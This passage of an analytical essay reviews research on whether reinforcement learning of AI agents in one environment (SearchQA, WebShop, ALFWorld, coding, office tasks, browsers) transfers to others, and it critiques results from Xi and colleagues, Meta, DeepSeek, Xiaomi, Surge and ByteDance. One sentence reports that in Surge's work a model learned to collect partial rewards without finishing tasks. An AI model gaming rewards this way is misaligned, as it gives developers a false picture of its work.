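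The agent trained on SearchQA has by far the highest ratio, mostly because its held-in gain is small. Its held-out gain is fairly ordinary, and the agent trained in TextCraft had a slightly larger one. If the SearchQA agent had gained the average 41.5 points at its own task, the same held-out gain would give a ratio of 0.14. Its held-in gain may be small partly because Xi and colleagues accept an answer only if it exactly matches the reference.

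The SearchQA agent's average gain of 5.91 points also depends heavily on two environments, BabyAI and WebShop. BabyAI scores rose by 5.91 to 13.33 points after training in any of the other four environments, so much of the agent's gain there is probably unrelated to searching. Perhaps any practice at issuing commands over several turns helps. The gain in WebShop, which also has a search box, does look specific to search. Without WebShop, the average falls to 1.7 points.

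Almost nothing transferred in the other direction. Training in the other four environments changed the SearchQA score by between −1.78 and +2.09 points, so agents seem to need training on search itself to get better at it.

### What carried over, and what didn't

Xi and colleagues compared attempts at the same WebShop task before and after SearchQA training. The base model pasted the customer's whole request into the search box, got many irrelevant products, and struggled to pick out the important details from the long results pages. The trained model searched for the key details and found the right item. This fits the shared sub-skills argument well, because writing queries and reading results are useful in both environments. These skills are narrow, though, and an agent filling in a spreadsheet would have little use for them.

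A more general ability, trying something else after a failure, transferred less well. In one SearchQA example, two agents failed on their first search. The one trained on SearchQA made its queries more specific until it recovered, while the one trained in ALFWorld kept issuing nearly identical searches and getting the same results. One example can't show how common this is. But ALFWorld requires a lot of persistence, and the agent evidently hadn't learned a form of it that worked with a search engine.

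Xi and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini sort failed attempts into eight kinds. Confirmation bias, in which an agent settles on an answer and stops checking it, made up more than 10% of failures in every setting, including the environments where the agents had trained. In WebShop, losing track of earlier steps accounted for 4.3% of failures by the agent trained there and 21.9% of failures by agents trained elsewhere. These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often each mistake happened overall. They do suggest that RL on whole tasks left agents fairly weak at checking their own work, which is one of the abilities that should make an agent general.

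Xi and colleagues' explanation for the negative results is less convincing. They think the agent trained in BabyAI came to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI supplies, and so couldn't work out a valid action in environments that don't supply one. Its WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. But when the 3-billion-parameter model trained on the same lists, its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. Its ALFWorld score fell from 13.19 to 4.50, while the larger model's rose slightly. The models may well have come to depend on the lists, but that doesn't explain why they got worse in different environments.

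Training in other environments generally transferred poorly to ALFWorld. It responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", which gives an agent no hint about what it did wrong. Office software often has menus that show what is possible and error messages that sometimes explain the problem, so ALFWorld may be a harder test than many real programs.

### Training in more than one environment

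The SearchQA agent's score in ALFWorld fell by almost ten points to 16.75%. When Xi and colleagues then trained the agent in ALFWorld, it reached 94.00%, slightly above the 92.00% of an agent trained only there. Its SearchQA score fell only from 46.12% to 42.92%. For this pair, skill transfer was negative, but reusing the training recipe in the second environment worked very well.

Xi and colleagues trained the larger model in one environment and then in another, covering all twenty possible sequences. The score in the first environment fell by an average of 2 points during the later training. The largest drop was 9.25 points, in TextCraft after training on SearchQA. They conclude that an agent trained this way generally matches or exceeds one trained only in the later environment, but their full results are a little less favourable. The agent could still learn the later environment, but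 the earlier training didn't usually help. It scored higher than the agent trained only in the later environment in just 5 of the 20 sequences, and 2.3 points lower on average.

The same results provide a weak test of Amodei's breadth argument, which is about training in many more than two environments. Agents trained in one environment gained an average of 3.4 points in the held-out environments, and agents trained in two gained an average of 3.8 points in the remaining three. If breadth quickly produced wide generalisation, one might expect a larger rise, especially since the agents trained in two environments also had more training in total.

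The order of training mattered much more than the number of environments. Agents trained in ALFWorld and then WebShop lost an average of 4.9 points in the other three environments, while agents trained in WebShop and then ALFWorld gained 7.5. Xi and colleagues suggest, based on a different pair of environments, that moving from an easy environment to a hard one gives better results. The difference could also come from large variation between individual training runs, which is hard to rule out without repeated runs.

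Finally, Xi and colleagues trained one model on a shuffled mixture of tasks from all five environments. They report that it did well in all of them, and that training in one environment after another led to similar scores. They plot the mixed model's scores but don't tabulate them, so it is hard to tell whether joint training improved on the specialists. Because the mixture included every environment, this experiment couldn't test transfer to a new one.

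### When training elsewhere lowers scores

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Zhihan Liu, Lin Guan and colleagues at Meta used the same design with the company's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model and got worse results. Two of their four environments, WebShop and ALFWorld, also appear in the experiments by Xi and colleagues. The other two are Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory.

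The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the Meta team had to prepare it first. They made one starting model with 20 steps of RL in WebShop, which raised its success rate there to 34.4%. In SciWorld, success stayed near zero even after extensive RL, because RL had almost no successes to reinforce. The team therefore made another starting model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example solutions. The examples were expert solutions in SciWorld and the model's own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop, with none from Sokoban.

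These are the success rates, in percent, after 150 steps of RL from the fine-tuned model. Each is an average over the last four saved versions of the model, and the team repeated every experiment three times.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
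| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

Every held-out score fell with one starting model, and four of the six fell with the other, some by much more. Training the second model in ALFWorld, for instance, cut its WebShop success rate from 34.4% to 15.2%. In the experiments by Xi and colleagues, training in ALFWorld raised the WebShop score by 5.72 points.

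Different model families may explain some of this disagreement, but the starting points probably matter too. The Llama model owed its 34.4% in WebShop to recent training there, and it lost much of that when it was trained on something else. Such forgetting is a real problem for a developer, but it is different from a failure to transfer. The Qwen models in the comparison had no such training to forget. Forgetting doesn't explain all of the Llama losses, however. Training in WebShop cut the model's success in ALFWorld from 25.8% to 10.8%, although this version had no earlier training in ALFWorld.

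The SFT warm-up changed which skills the model lost. Training in Sokoban cut WebShop success from 34.4% to 15.0% without the warm-up, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. The warm-up didn't include Sokoban examples and didn't protect the model's score there. Training in WebShop left the Sokoban score level without the warm-up, but lowered it from 14.1% to 9.0% with it. A model can therefore look robust because its developers trained it on examples from the test environment, which makes transfer harder to judge in a commercial product.

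Step-by-step thinking mattered even more. The Meta team repeated the runs with the model issuing commands without writing out its reasoning. An agent trained this way in ALFWorld often did about as well there, but when training started from the fine-tuned model, its WebShop success was 1.0% instead of 30.5%. The team's explanation is that an agent that doesn't reason learns shortcuts that work only where it trained. Agents trained in WebShop, however, did better at Sokoban without thinking. The overall result is still mildly encouraging for agents like deep research, which start from reasoning models.

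### Which environments do the least damage

The Meta team also asked what makes an environment good to train in when nobody knows where the agent will be used. They ranked the environments by how well agents trained in each one did in the others. With the fine-tuned starting model, SciWorld came first, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld.

Realism didn't predict the order. ALFWorld involves the same sort of object handling as SciWorld, yet agents trained on Sokoban's abstract grid kept more of their SciWorld ability than agents trained in ALFWorld (13.0% against 10.0%). The team found that two other properties matched the order better. One is the amount of information in each observation, measured as the average number of characters, which ranges from 1,572 in ALFWorld to 3,114 in Sokoban. The other is how much planning a task needs, measured as the average number of steps an agent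 takes, with every failure counted as 50 steps. Sokoban and SciWorld score fairly high on both, while WebShop needs less planning and ALFWorld shows less information.

A pattern is easy to find with only four environments and two properties, and the team calls this evidence indicative rather than conclusive. The planning measure is also rather crude. It is the average number of steps, with failures counted as 50, so it partly measures how often the model fails. ALFWorld averages 42.0 steps and Sokoban 44.0. The team ruled out one alternative explanation, that Sokoban agents forgot less because they had learned less. After twice as much training, the Sokoban agent's held-in gain rose from about 36 to 68 points, and Sokoban still ranked above WebShop and ALFWorld.

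They then tested the information property directly by adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw in half of its training attempts, without changing the task. A household task might include the detail that the wall is blue, or that a monitor is showing a shopping page. Of 15 held-out scores, 11 rose compared with ordinary training, 3 fell and 1 didn't change, for an average improvement of 2.8 points. Only one of the 15 beat the starting model's score, so the distractions mostly reduced the damage that training did to held-out performance. The results also don't quite prove the original claim, because learning to ignore clutter may be different from learning to use rich information.

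If the finding holds up, it supports training agents on web research, since web pages contain plenty of both useful and irrelevant text. It also weakens the case for the close imitations of office software that companies build. An exact copy of Slack may be the best way to teach an agent to use Slack, but its realism alone would be no reason to expect the agent to perform better in other programs.

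Another option is to train an agent to learn about each new environment as it works. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a grid game in which the meanings of the four movement buttons change from one environment to the next. The agent played four games in each environment and could write itself a note between them. Its success rate in the fourth game rose from 28% to 76% during training, and its scores also improved in an alchemy game and a simulated computer terminal that it hadn't trained on. The terminal result is hard to interpret because the agent did no better on later tasks in a series than on earlier ones, and good notes should have helped with the later ones. The team says the cause needs more investigation.

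### Training on mathematics alone

Related experiments train a model on mathematics and test it on other subjects. These tests are further from computer use, but the models are often larger. In one study that includes a tool, *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 models a Python interpreter, trained them only on mathematics problems, and tested them with the same interpreter on questions from subjects such as physics, biology and business. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.2% accuracy on three general tests, compared with 44.7% for the standard instruction-tuned model without the tool. At 32 billion parameters, the figures were 62.0% and 51.8%.

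The standard models did worse when they had the interpreter, scoring 38.7% and 46.6%. Compared with those scores, the gains are larger, about 15 points at each size. But much of this may come from learning to call the tool properly. On one mathematics test, giving the smaller standard model the interpreter cut its accuracy from 51.9% to 18.0%, which suggests trouble with the format more than a loss of mathematical ability. When training began from the plain pretrained model, the share of its tool calls in the correct format rose from 30% to 100%. This is a useful form of transfer, since an agent that learns to use Python for algebra can also use it for chemistry, but it doesn't show that the agent could learn to use an unfamiliar tool.

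In the remaining studies, the model answers questions with no environment to act in, and the results conflict. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, separately by RL and by SFT. RL raised its average on four tests of other reasoning, including science, code and planning, from about 30% to about 51% (the paper prints 60.0, which doesn't match the four scores). RL also raised the average on tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, from 45.7% to 53.2%. SFT on a larger model's solutions also improved other reasoning, but it lowered the average on the tests that need little reasoning to 21.1% or 29.0%, depending on the kind of solutions. SFT results are therefore a poor guide to how far RL generalises.

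*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results. It compares 18 open RL-trained models with the models they started from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87% in the subjects the models had trained on and fell by 3.19% in other subjects, though one coding model's 23.31% fall accounts for some of that decline. In the paper's own training runs, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on mathematics improved performance on code and vice versa, but neither reliably helped with law, finance or medicine.

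The difference in starting models may explain much of the conflict. Huan and colleagues began with a model that had only been pre-trained and hadn't yet learned to answer questions in the expected way. Its score on the planning test rose from 10.7% to 65.4% with RL and to almost 69% with SFT, so nearly any training on worked problems seems to have been enough to raise it. Hu and colleagues excluded models at that stage. A model that already knows how to answer has less to gain on other subjects from training on mathematics.

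Transfer probably also depends on what the model learned in pre-training. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes RL on six kinds of problem with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models improved readily at mathematics, code and science, which are common in pre-training data, even when the RL covered other subjects. This supports the elicitation view. If that view is right, an agent trained on web research might improve at office tasks that people have written about extensively, but much less at using a company's private software. In the same study, selecting training problems by difficulty, a common way to make RL more efficient, improved results within a subject but reduced transfer to others.

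### What a fair transfer test needs

Several of these results are easy to misread as evidence for or against transfer. A test should start from a model with no special practice in the test environment, so that forgetting isn't mistaken for failed transfer. The model should still succeed there some of the time, because a real improvement may not show up in a score near zero. The Meta team left SciWorld out of half its comparisons for this reason.

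The test also needs to separate research skill from familiarity with commands and answer formats. One way is to train a comparison model on a simple task in the same format, such as copying a value from one place to another. If that model improves as much on spreadsheets as a model trained on research, the research training contributed little. This comparison would have helped with BabyAI, where scores rose after nearly any training, and with the mathematics experiments.

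Most of the environments differ in subject, commands and feedback at once, so when transfer fails, researchers can't tell which difference was responsible. A better design would vary the task and the interface separately, repeat each training run and use several source environments. TextCraft was the worst training environment for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose held-out performance fell by 0.66 points, but the best for the 7-billion-parameter one, so results from a single pair of environments are weak evidence about transfer in general.

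Even in a well-designed test of this kind, the agents would differ greatly from deep research. The agents that acted in environments had at most 8 billion parameters, apart from those that used a Python interpreter. During training, a SearchQA agent could take at most five turns per question, whereas deep research may browse for half an hour. None of the transfer tests required a mouse or a screen. The agents in the main comparisons were also trained in one environment at a time, so these comparisons barely test the breadth argument.

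Model size could bias the results in either direction. A small model may transfer less because it lacks other skills a new task requires, or more because it still has basic skills to learn that are useful everywhere. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, going from 3 to 7 billion parameters barely changed the average held-out gain, but that is a narrow range.

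## What developers found when they trained larger models on different task mixes

Several companies have tested transfer in models with more than a hundred billion parameters, far larger than those Xi and colleagues or the Meta team trained. They usually describe these tests in a new model's technical report as ablations, which remove or isolate one ingredient of the training to measure its effect. The companies choose the comparisons and often publish only some of the scores, so the results are harder to check than those from the small models.

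### Search and code compared with varied tasks

DeepSeek ran the most direct of these tests. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company started with a version of V3.2 that had finished SFT but had no RL, then trained it with RL only on synthetic agent tasks, such as planning a trip under a long list of constraints. It compared the result with the SFT model and with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an earlier release whose agent RL used only search and code environments.

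The comparison used three benchmarks. tau2-Bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe test work with outside software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving a model tools. RL on the synthetic tasks raised scores substantially on all three, while RL on search and code didn't improve them. The recipe worked again on a new kind of task, which supports recipe reuse. But the gains from training on search and code didn't carry over to other tools, which counts against skill transfer.

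DeepSeek trained the finished V3.2 on 50,275 search tasks and 24,667 coding tasks, but only 4,417 of the varied synthetic tasks. DeepSeek doesn't give the numbers for V3.2-Exp, but if the balance was similar, the synthetic tasks improved general tool use more than the search and coding tasks did, despite being outnumbered seventeen to one.

DeepSeek plots the scores from this experiment but tabulates only those of the finished model. Without writing out its reasoning, that model scored 77.2% on tau2-Bench, 38.6% on MCP-Universe and 26.5% on MCP-Mark. It had trained on all the data, not only the synthetic tasks, so these scores don't measure how much the synthetic tasks contributed.

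The comparison's baseline is also a problem, because V3.2-Exp is a separate model and DeepSeek doesn't state that it began RL from the same point as V3.2. Before RL, V3.2 learned from the output of specialist models, including one for general agent tasks, so it may have started with better scores. Suppose V3.2 scored 60% on some test before RL, while V3.2-Exp scored 50% before RL and 60% afterwards. Comparing the two 60% scores would suggest that search and code training had no effect, when it had added 10 points. V3.2-Exp's RL also included reasoning problems and training on human preferences, which could have hidden a gain or loss from the search and code training.

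Another difficulty is that the synthetic tasks resemble the benchmarks more than search and coding do. In the synthetic tasks, as in tau2-Bench, an agent calls ready-made functions to query a database. DeepSeek reports that none of the benchmarks' environments or sets of tools appeared in RL. The model therefore learned to handle unfamiliar tools, though they were similar in type to those it had trained on.

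### How DeepSeek made its varied tasks

DeepSeek had an agent build the environments. The agent starts with a category, such as travel planning, and has a command line and a search tool. It collects data from the internet, stores it in a database, and writes functions for querying it, such as one that lists all the hotels in a city. Then it writes a simple task, a program that solves the task, and another that checks the solution. The solving program can use only the functions and its own logic, not the database itself, which guarantees that an agent with the same functions could find an answer. The agent then makes the task harder in stages, adding functions as needed.

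One of the resulting tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. On the second day, the limits on meals and tickets depend on the price of the hotel. Finding a plan that meets every condition requires searching many combinations, but a short program can check any plan.

DeepSeek then applied RL to these tasks and kept only those that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, because the others gave RL no successes to reinforce. This left 1,827 environments with an average of 2.4 tasks each. The remaining tasks were still hard. On a sample of 50, V3.2-Exp succeeded on 12% of single attempts and GPT-5 on 62%.

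Having an agent build the environments is a promising way to broaden training, because nobody has to write each one by hand. It also partly addresses Sutskever's worry about environments modelled on benchmarks, although people still decide what kinds of environment the agent builds. But the 1,827 environments have much the same structure, with a database, some functions and a program that checks the answer. They don't give practice at operating a computer through its screen, or at writing something whose quality is a matter of judgement.

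The experiment also doesn't test Amodei's breadth argument, because DeepSeek doesn't compare training on different numbers of environments.

### Xiaomi's coding agent

A month after DeepSeek's report, the Chinese company Xiaomi published a more optimistic result. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 309 billion parameters that was trained on coding in about 120,000 environments. In a typical task, the agent gets a real problem from the software site GitHub, edits the files, runs commands, and earns a reward if the program passes its tests. Xiaomi reports that this training also improved the model's performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning, and suggests that it develops "broadly transferable problem-solving capabilities".

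What the model trained on is slightly unclear. Xiaomi introduces the finding as a result of training on its full mix, which also contained 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 general tool-use tasks, but labels the graph as the effects of coding RL. The list of training data contains exactly 120,000 coding tasks, so it seems more likely that the model trained on coding alone. If so, the result supports skill transfer, but if the model trained on the whole mix, much of the improvement could be recipe reuse. Xiaomi also shows these scores only on a graph, not in a table.

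Assuming that the training was on code alone, there are several ways in which both companies could be right.

Xiaomi compared its coding agent with the SFT model it was trained from, which avoids the possible mismatch between starting points in DeepSeek's comparison. If V3.2-Exp started well behind V3.2, search and code training may have helped it in ways DeepSeek's comparison couldn't detect. Xiaomi's SFT model had also learned from millions of examples, including some agent tasks, so coding practice could have strengthened skills the model already had, which would fit the elicitation view.

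The number of training tasks could matter as well. Xiaomi used almost five times as many coding tasks as DeepSeek did for the finished DeepSeek-V3.2, and some transfer may appear only after a lot of training. However, neither company publishes the scores needed to check this, which would show performance on tasks outside the training mix at different amounts of training.

Written reasoning may also affect how well training transfers to other tasks. DeepSeek ran its synthetic-task experiment with the model's reasoning switched off. The Meta team's small agents often lost more ability on other tasks when trained without reasoning, which is also one of the likelier ways for training on code to improve other skills. In the finished V3.2, switching reasoning on added 3.1 points on tau2-Bench, 7.3 on MCP-Universe and 11.5 on MCP-Mark. Xiaomi doesn't specify in its text whether its comparison used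 reasoning.

Different tests probably explain part of the disagreement too. Xiaomi's claim covers mathematics and general reasoning, while all three of DeepSeek's tests involve unfamiliar tools. Training on coding could improve mathematics and reasoning without making an agent any better at changing an airline booking.

Scale and the choice of tests seem the most likely explanations, but the published results can't separate them. Someone would need to train the same SFT model twice, once on code and once on varied tasks, and give both versions the same tests.

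### Different training data for the same small model

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, though with a model of only 4 billion parameters. They put Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct in a sandbox with a command line, a file editor and a way to declare the task finished, then used RL to train copies of it on different kinds of data.

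The developers' own method, LLM-in-Sandbox RL, trains agents on ordinary reading tasks. The documents are files in the sandbox, often mixed with unrelated ones, and the agent has to find what it needs and write its answer to another file. This somewhat resembles web research, except that the agent searches local files instead of the web. For comparison, the developers trained other copies of the model on mathematics, on software engineering, and on the same reading tasks with the documents placed in the prompt.

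These are the scores in the sandbox, in percent. The middle column is an average over mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine, long documents and instruction following.

| Training data | Six non-software subjects | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.1 | 11.2 |
| Software engineering | 26.3 | 17.4 |
| Mathematics | 34.1 | 15.2 |
| Reading, with documents in the prompt | 31.4 | 16.2 |
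| Reading, with documents as files | 36.1 | 12.8 |

Training on software raised the software score by 6.2 points but the average of the other scores by only 0.2, which looks more like DeepSeek's result than Xiaomi's. Training on files raised the average by 10 points. Most of that gain came from subjects other than long documents, the subject most like the training, so skills transferred. The file training was closer to research than anything in DeepSeek's or Xiaomi's coding data, but it did little for software engineering.

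Much of the improvement probably came from learning to use the sandbox at all. Before training, the small model scored 32.5% in mathematics with the sandbox and 46.0% without it. It took an average of 23.7 turns per task in the sandbox and often accomplished little. After training, it averaged 7.0 turns, and its mathematics score in the sandbox rose to 53.3%. Training on the same reading tasks without a sandbox raised the six-subject average in the sandbox by only 2.4 points, so practice using the computer seems to have mattered more than the reading.

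A larger model that could already use the sandbox gained much less. Cheng and colleagues gave the same training to Qwen3-Coder, a 30-billion-parameter model specialised in code. Its score on long documents rose by 12.2 points, but the average change in the other five subjects was 0.3 points, and scores fell in two of them. Its software engineering score rose from 45.0% to 48.0%. When a weak agent improves across many subjects, the improvement may therefore be mostly a one-off gain from learning to use tools, and leading models have already had that gain.

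### From office tasks to software engineering

The best-documented case of transfer in a larger model comes from Surge AI, a company that sells training data. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, on only 363 tasks. The tasks imitate 27 categories of professional work and involve spreadsheets, slides, calendars, files, web searches and browsers, but none involve software engineering. A successful attempt usually takes 30 to 40 turns of tool use. A program then grades the files or other results the agent leaves behind, one criterion at a time.

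The base model rarely completed these tasks even in four attempts, so Surge began with SFT. It had another open model, Kimi K2.6, attempt the same 363 tasks, then trained the Qwen model to imitate 3,000 of Kimi's best attempts. Surge then ran RL for a single pass through the tasks, with eight attempts at each, or about 2,900 in all.

The reward gave partial credit for each criterion met. It also raised a poor attempt's score to as much as 0.40 for making tool calls, using several different tools and finishing normally. An agent that met two criteria out of ten could receive 0.40 instead of 0.20. In a trial with four attempts per task, the agent fully succeeded at least once on only 16.8% of tasks but earned some reward on 82.7%. Surge had earlier tried rewarding parts of an attempt separately but stopped because the model learned to collect those rewards instead of finishing the task.

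Scores, in percent, before and after the whole of this training:

| Test | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks from the same collection | 10.0 | 27.5 | +17.5 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2 | 31.8 | +9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changing real software) | 20.5 | 26.3 | +5.8 |
| tau2-Bench (customer service) | 54.8 | 60.1 | +5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling functions) | 55.7 | 59.2 | +3.5 |
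| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9 | 47.7 | +2.8 |

In Surge's results, the average gain on the five outside tests was 5.4 points, or about 0.3 points for every point gained on new tasks from the same collection. The equivalent figure for the 7-billion-parameter agents that Xi and colleagues trained was about 0.08. Surge's ratio is rather uncertain because its own test has only 40 tasks, so the 17.5-point gain there means seven more tasks completed.

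The rise on SWE-Bench Pro is the strongest evidence. After training, the model solved about 42 more of the 731 tasks, in a field that the training left out. The Toolathlon result is less convincing, because Surge modelled its collection on that benchmark and reused some of its tools and their descriptions. Surge also considered Toolathlon scores when choosing the base model and the model to imitate. Terminal-Bench 2 wasn't entirely new either, because the training included command-line work. The tau2-Bench scores come from an earlier round of evaluation than the others.

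Mehta and colleagues also looked at how training changed the agent's behaviour. In one library task, the original model produced a partial list of 44 books, read its own list back, and reported that the catalogue was complete. The trained model compared two versions of the data and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors before it continued. The comparison concentrated on tasks where the trained model had succeeded and the original had failed, so examples like this overstate the improvement.

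Measurements over all 731 software tasks avoid that problem. The share of attempts in which the agent ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. Repeated information fell from 22.5% to 14.3% of what the agent retrieved, and the average number of lines of code it added fell from 415.5 to 111.7. No software task had taught the agent to run tests, so the increase in testing is what the shared sub-skills argument predicts. In the experiments by Xi and colleagues, by contrast, agents often stayed poor at checking their own work.

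More checking doesn't always help. The final DeepSeek-V3.2 model often rechecked its work until it reached its context limit, particularly in MCP-Mark's GitHub and browser tasks. DeepSeek doesn't attribute the repeated checking to any part of the training.

Surge's experiment can't show whether RL caused the transfer, because the Qwen model may have copied good working habits from Kimi K2.6 during SFT. Testing the model between SFT and RL would have helped settle this. The training was also very brief for such a large model, which suggests that it brought out existing abilities more than it built new ones. The cause of the transfer matters for forecasting what RL on research will do, though it hardly matters to a company that wants a better agent.

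There was also only one full training run, and another might have given smaller gains. Surge has a commercial interest in showing that its kind of data generalises. Mehta and colleagues are fairly open about the scientific limits, describing their results as point estimates and not claiming statistical significance.

The study supports skill transfer from a varied set of office tasks, but not from web research alone. When Surge continued RL for a second and third pass over the same 363 tasks, performance didn't improve and eventually fell. Mehta and colleagues suggest that adding more diverse tasks would help more than repeating the same ones, but they didn't test this by training on a larger collection.

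### From web pages to desktops and phones

Surge's agent used its tools through text commands, whereas ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 mostly works from screenshots by clicking, typing and scrolling (*UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, 2025). UI-TARS-2 is therefore a better test of whether practice on the web helps an agent operate other software.

Two of its main sets of RL tasks took place mostly in a browser. In GUI-Browsing, the agent answered questions much like those used for deep research, but it had to find everything through screenshots, without direct access to a search engine. In GUI-General, it carried out operations on 690 websites. ByteDance also trained the agent on small browser games and on tasks where it could use terminals and other tools.

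After RL, the score on Online-Mind2Web, a test of tasks on websites, rose from 83.7% to 88.2%. On OSWorld, which uses desktop software, it rose from 43.0% to 47.5%, and on AndroidWorld, which uses phone apps, from 64.6% to 73.3%. The OSWorld gain is 4.5 percentage points; ByteDance's figure of nearly 10.5% is relative to the starting score.

Browser RL removed about 28% of the remaining failures on websites, 25% on phones and 8% on desktops. By that measure, transfer to phones was strong and transfer to desktops fairly weak. Scores rose at least as much outside the browser as inside it, but the website score was already high and had less room to rise.

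The agent was already familiar with both kinds of device. ByteDance says only that they were not "the primary focus" of training, and its system for collecting SFT examples covered both computers and phones. The previous model, UI-TARS-1.5, had already scored 42.5% on OSWorld and 64.2% on AndroidWorld, almost the same as UI-TARS-2 before its final RL. So the result suggests that RL in a browser can improve existing skills on other devices, which is a weaker form of transfer than learning to use an unfamiliar device.

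It is also unclear whether the browser tasks were responsible, because the merged model combined browser agents with agents trained on games, terminals and other tools. ByteDance trained each specialist separately, starting from the same SFT model, and then merged them by taking a weighted average of their parameters.

The OSWorld and AndroidWorld scores after RL are the same as those of the finished UI-TARS-2, so they seem to be the merged model's scores, and any of the specialists may have contributed to them. For example, practice with files and terminals could plausibly help with desktop tasks. Testing the browser specialists on their own could separate these effects, but ByteDance doesn't report their desktop or phone scores.

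### Training on several kinds of task together

ByteDance chose merging because it found joint RL across such different tasks unstable and too expensive. It reports that, on tasks that combine several domains, the merged model did almost as well as the best specialist in each. Merging is therefore a cheap way to get several skills into one agent, but this result doesn't show that joint training improves performance, since no model was trained on all the tasks together and the merged model only approached the specialists.

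DeepSeek and Xiaomi also start with specialists but combine them through further training. DeepSeek trained six, including ones for search, coding and general agent work, and used their output to train a single model. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, this model did slightly worse than the specialists until a round of RL on mixed tasks closed the gap. DeepSeek gives no scores for this comparison.

Xiaomi does publish figures. In its method, the combined model attempts tasks, and the specialist for each subject scores every token it writes. These are some of the scores in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, in percent:

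| Test | Before combining | Best specialist | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-Bench (customer service) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts on the web) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The combined model roughly matched the specialists at customer service and software repair, but kept only about a third of the specialist's advantage in web research. The best specialist for BrowseComp came from supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, which may have made its skill harder to transfer to the combined model. Developers can evidently put many skills into one model without losing much, but these results don't show that training on one kind of task made the model better than a specialist at another.

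ByteDance ran a smaller experiment that comes closer. Models learned one kind of information-seeking task using either the screen alone or the screen with extra tools. A hybrid model practised both methods, while each comparison model practised only one. All the models trained on the same total amount of data, so the hybrid had half as much practice with each method, but it still beat the screen-only model at the screen-only version of the task.

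This is the clearest gain from joint training in these studies, and it weakens the argument that operating a screen is too different from other tool use for skills to carry over. The extra tools make the research much easier. The finished UI-TARS-2 scored 29.6% on the English version of BrowseComp with them and 7.0% with the screen alone. Practice with the tools may have taught the hybrid model how to approach the questions, so it had less to learn about finding the same information through the screen.

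The result is narrower than Sun's claim that research, computer use and slides help one another, because both halves of the training used the same kind of question. ByteDance also presents it mainly as training curves. A similar experiment with web research and spreadsheet work would be much more informative.

### From finding facts to writing reports

Research itself may consist of several skills that don't transfer well to one another. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) say that open research agents often generalise poorly across types of research task. They distinguish between finding an obscure fact, supporting claims with reliable citations, and combining many sources into a readable report. In their view, training on questions with a single short answer mainly teaches agents to find obscure facts.

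They say this is why they designed a training method that covers all three. It uses about 8,000 synthetic tasks, each with a *rubric tree* that breaks a good answer down into smaller and smaller requirements. For tasks with verifiable answers, a program checks each of the smallest requirements, such as whether a date is right or a source supports a claim, and combines the results into a score.

Open-ended reports need a different kind of score. A judge model rates the agent's report and a reference report against the same tree, and the method then calculates:

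score = agent's rating / (agent's rating + reference's rating)

A score above 0.5 means that the judge rated the agent's report higher than a reference report that another model wrote. If the agent's report gets 0.60 and the reference gets 0.65, the score is 0.48, a narrow loss. The score still depends on the judge's taste and on the reference.

After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on these tasks, the largest QUEST model, which has 35 billion parameters, scored 64.6% on BrowseComp, 30.7% on a test of answers with citations, and 48.2% on a test of research reports. Xie and colleagues report that it outperformed several proprietary systems, including OpenAI's deep research. Because they trained it for all three skills, these results are evidence that the same training recipe can be reused for each skill, not that learning one skill improves the others.

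OpenAI's mix of open-ended and checkable tasks for deep research is consistent with Xie and colleagues' diagnosis. If an agent that is good at finding facts needs separate training to write a good report about them, it will probably need separate training to build a good spreadsheet too. But the agents Xie and colleagues criticise are mostly smaller than the leading commercial ones and trained on narrower data, so broader training may already have reduced the problem.

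## From deep research to general agents: the product record

In less than two years, OpenAI combined deep research with an agent that operated web pages, moved research and computer use onto general-purpose models, and withdrew the combined agent. This history is a rough test of Tobin's forecast, but not a controlled one, because OpenAI usually changed the base model, the tools and the training tasks at the same time.

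### What Operator and deep research each lacked

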